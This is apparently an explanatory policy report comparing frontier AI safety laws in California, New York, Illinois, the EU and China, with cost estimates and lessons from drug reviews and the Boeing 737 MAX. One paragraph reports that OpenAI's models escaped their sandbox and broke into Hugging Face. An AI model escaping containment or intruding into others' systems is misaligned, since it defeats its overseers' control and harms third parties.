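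| Design | What must happen before launch | Days added | Cost in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework and report | The developer puts its rules and results online | None, if staff write during testing | Staff time |
| Audit of each model | An outside auditor examines the final version | 21 | $215 million |
| Official approval | A government body agrees to the release | 60 | $605 million |

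The 21-day and 60-day figures are assumptions, and both totals include $5 million for tests. A yearly audit of the whole company need not delay any launch.

### Publishing in California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were.

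The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release. The law sets no minimum testing time, and no official has to read the report before the release.

Other duties continue after launch. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. They must also explain any material change to their framework within 30 days of making it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who handle these risks and report a serious danger.

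The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The company in the worked example loses that much in less than two and a half hours of delay. If it skipped the three weeks of tests it promised in its framework, a court would have to find more than 200 violations for the penalties to equal the money saved.

A company also writes the framework it has to follow. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer that promises 15 days of outside testing can therefore break the law by allowing only ten, while one that promises "appropriate" testing probably can't. That gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks, although customers and critics can see when a framework is vague.

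The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 during the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law but did not say whether it was investigating.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody died or was injured and the harm was not catastrophic. The law counts some deception by a model as an incident, but not if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. The California Attorney General's lawsuit over the break-in relies on older laws instead.

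New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments signed in March brought it close to SB 53, with additions on incidents, company ownership, penalties and oversight. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

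New York may still end up with the stronger system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write and enforce rules. The department could specify what a useful report must contain, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.

### Independent audits

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 an auditor will check once a year whether a developer complies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at that pace most models would be released before the next audit.

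California has taken a more cautious route, with a law that lets developers choose whether to hire outside auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law, which was approved on September 9 and requires the state to set criteria for these "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Developers can pay the auditors at market rates but can't tie the payment to the result.

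Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to move faster. His order asked a panel of experts to consider placing auditors inside the companies to check whether safety frameworks meet adequate standards, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). An auditor inside the company can do much of the audit before the final model exists. If that cut the wait in the worked example from 21 days to seven, the delay and tests would cost $75 million instead of $215 million.

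The panel's recommendations appeared on November 18 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they include mandatory audits, a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, and the power for officials to order a dangerous system shut down. These are proposals, and legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

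The panel also wants California to license auditors and to consider assigning them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies. A state-assigned auditor would have less reason to worry about the next contract, but would still need the developer's cooperation to do the work well.

### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

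The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by red teaming), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

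A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. A developer that signs it agrees to send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market. It may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases. Signatories agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

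The AI Office doesn't approve models, so developers have to wait only as long as testing takes before a launch. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A fine near that level would exceed the cost of waiting in the worked example. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

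The part of the Act closest to ethics review will take effect later. It covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and education, and requires the supplier to assess a system before selling it, usually through an internal check. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026. A biased hiring tool can therefore reach European employers without that assessment for more than another year.

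### Official approval in China and a voluntary version in the United States

China comes closest to an approval system. Under rules in force since August 15, 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before launching.

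A national standard describes the tests. The company draws 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Other countries could usefully copy the limit on needless refusals, because a reviewer who checks only for harm will reward a model that refuses too much.

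Much of the assessment concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so passing it reveals little about whether a model could break into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, and would not have covered a test like OpenAI's in July. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity allow fines.

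The rules set no deadline for the regulator to decide. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on August 31. Regulators were still writing the rules for most of that period, so later products may have had a shorter wait.

The White House considered a similar power in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos raised fears about hacking. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. President Trump called off signing one order because he did not want to slow innovation. In June he signed another, asking developers to give the government access up to 30 days before a release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the June order gives the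 government no authority to approve or block a launch.

OpenAI submitted Astra for this review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government's testing framework is confidential and that neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, so outsiders can't judge what Astra's review involved.

An approval body also needs enough staff. The American government's AI testing center receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Suppose such a body can review two models a month and developers submit three. After six months, six models are waiting, and a newly submitted model must wait three months for its review to begin. In the worked example, that wait would cost the company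 about $900 million, even if no tests were added.

| Law | Before launch | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and model report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework and model report | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |
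| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Tests and risk reduction | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of revenue or €15 million | European Commission |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and filing | No set number of days | Suspension, and fines under other laws | Internet regulator and other agencies |

### Federal pre-emption and the Manchester Compact

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law for AI safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts so far, including an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. None of them is a statute, and the state laws remain in force.

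The House of Representatives has come closer to a national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have undergone audits by licensed auditors every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A three-week violation could have led to penalties of up to $21 million, about a tenth of what the company in the worked example would save by skipping the tests.

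A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 1 that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, which makes a federal minimum standard more likely than a federal ban on state rules. The president could still veto either.

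A task force that the White House announced in October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement for the G20, the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public good. The compact has no agreed text yet, and the principles don't include a required testing period or consequences for developers that don't comply.

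Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, but admits the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, so an agreement that binds American developers looks unlikely soon.

### Why a common rule costs each company less

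Waiting costs a company money partly because customers leave for a rival. If every rival has to wait too, those customers have no better product to switch to. If half of the $210 million in lost earnings in the worked example is business that rivals would take, a rule that binds them all reduces the loss to $105 million. With $5 million for the tests, the three-week delay then costs the company $110 million instead of $215 million.

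The company still wouldn't choose to wait, since waiting would avoid only $40 million of expected losses. But it has about half as much reason to fight the rule or look for a way around it. If rivals would have taken more than five-sixths of the lost earnings, the company would be better off with the rule than without it.

For society as a whole, the wait avoids $440 million of expected harm and costs $110 million, not counting users' losses. Users lose more under a common rule than when one company waits alone, because they can't switch to a rival's new model. The rule stops being worthwhile if users' losses exceed $330 million, or about $15.7 million a day.

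A common rule also needs a penalty large enough to stop an early launch. In the earlier case of two rivals, that meant more than $175 million, so a $1 million fine would not be enough.

Companies also save money when different governments accept the same work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in practice created a national standard, because their laws are similar and developers sell in all three states. Under SB 53, developers can use a system card as the required report if it contains the information the law requires.

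### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with Europe's rules for high-risk AI come from Renda and colleagues (2021), who worked for the European Commission. They put the yearly cost at €29,277 per AI system, nearly two-thirds of it for human oversight and checks of accuracy and robustness. A company without a quality management system would need to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

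Mueller (2021), of the Center for Data Innovation, used some of the same research to argue that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. The center is part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that he had applied the highest cost too widely, since most AI systems would not be high-risk and many companies already did some of the required work. Their objection is persuasive, but their own figures also came from modelling the law's effects before anyone had to comply with it.

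Neither estimate covers the developers of the largest models, for whom paperwork is probably a minor expense. Employing 20 people at $500,000 a year each to do nothing but write reports would cost $10 million a year, as much as one day of delay in the worked example. A law that adds no waiting time therefore costs such a company little, even if its forms take a lot of work.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

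Drug approval provides decades of data on how deadlines affect reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines of six months for priority applications and 12 months for ordinary ones, later shortened to ten.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined when drugs were approved from 1950 to 2005 and what happened to them afterwards. Once review deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The paper also compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

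| Later event | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Drugs were also not assigned to deadlines at random. Difficult applications may take longest and also cause more trouble later, which would produce part of the same pattern. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal that year. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines.

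The study is a warning for anyone designing an AI approval system, because moving the release decision from a company to a government does not remove the deadline if the government has one of its own. A safer rule would pause the review period whenever the reviewer asks for another test, and would never treat the end of that period as approval.

### What delegation did to the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows how an approval system can come to depend on the company it is checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. This saves time because they know the design well and can start early, but the manufacturer still pays them, as Boeing paid the people who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA.

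The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without the pilots' command, based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials either didn't learn of the change or didn't understand what it meant. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after false sensor readings set off the software.

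The US House transportation committee's final report in September 2020 found that the delegation had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. This gave Boeing a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

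Delegation made it easier for Boeing to control what the FAA knew, but it didn't cause the crashes by itself. Boeing chose the design, and a fully independent reviewer with incomplete information could also have missed the fault. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who acts for it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those people.

Boeing lost far more time than it saved when American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the company put the direct cost at about $20 billion. An AI auditor who is paid by the developer, works in its offices and hopes to keep the contract would face similar pressure. Boeing's experience supports California's idea of having officials choose the auditor.

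### The case against mandatory review

The drug deadlines also provide the best argument for speed. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by bringing them new drugs sooner, compared with at most 56,000 years lost to unsafe drugs. Both studies can be right, since a deadline may let through more bad drugs and still save lives overall. An AI model that helps researchers find treatments could have similar benefits, though few models will save lives as directly as a drug.

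The burden on small firms depends on where a law sets its threshold. A quality management system costing €330,000 takes 3.3% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns €10 million, and almost nothing from one that earns €10 billion. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, warned that conflicting state rules could push smaller services out of some states. That concern is fair for rules that cover everyone who uses AI, but it applies much less to SB 53, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

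Paperwork can take time away from testing, because the people who understand the tests also have to write them up. If a team of 30 loses six people to reports, it has a fifth less time to look for new dangers. Fixed tests are also a problem, because a Chinese developer that knows what the question bank covers can train its model to pass without otherwise making it safer. Regulators can reduce the paperwork by accepting one report for several laws, and they can make the tests harder to train for by keeping some questions secret.

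The hardest objection to answer is that rivals abroad may not have to follow the law. A country can apply its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU does, so a foreign company gains nothing in that market by skipping the tests. But it gains in other markets, and it can keep training better models while its competitors wait. In the worked example, suppose a fifth of the business at risk would go to rivals outside the rule. The three-week delay would then cost the company $131 million, which is more than the $110 million under a rule that binds everyone but still far less than the cost of waiting alone. A partial agreement is therefore worth having if it covers the rivals that customers would switch to.

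### Speed as a reward for good review

A law can also use the cost of delay to encourage testing. Suppose a new model normally waits 21 days for an audit, but only seven if an approved auditor has worked inside the company for the past six months. The faster review would save the company in the worked example 14 days, worth $140 million. The company would pay for a permanent audit team to get that faster review, and the team would also see tests run long before any launch.

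Faster review risks becoming the norm for well-connected companies. Google created its "Green Lane" because it was in a hurry, not because its products had earned a faster review. A developer should lose access to faster review if it hides a test result or launches a version the auditor hasn't seen, and the official who grants access shouldn't have a quota.

The other reward is legal protection. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a court can consider it and still find the company liable. The value of this protection is easy to overestimate. Suppose the company in the worked example has done the tests, faces a 1% risk of an incident, and would pay $5 billion on average if one happened, for an expected liability of $50 million. If the audit lowered the chance of having to pay by a fifth, it would save the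 company an expected $10 million, enough to justify one extra day of waiting.

Complete immunity would save the company all $50 million, the equivalent of five days of delay, but it would leave victims without compensation and remove the company's reason to be careful once it had the certificate. Faster review is the better reward because it is worth more to the company and takes no rights away from victims.
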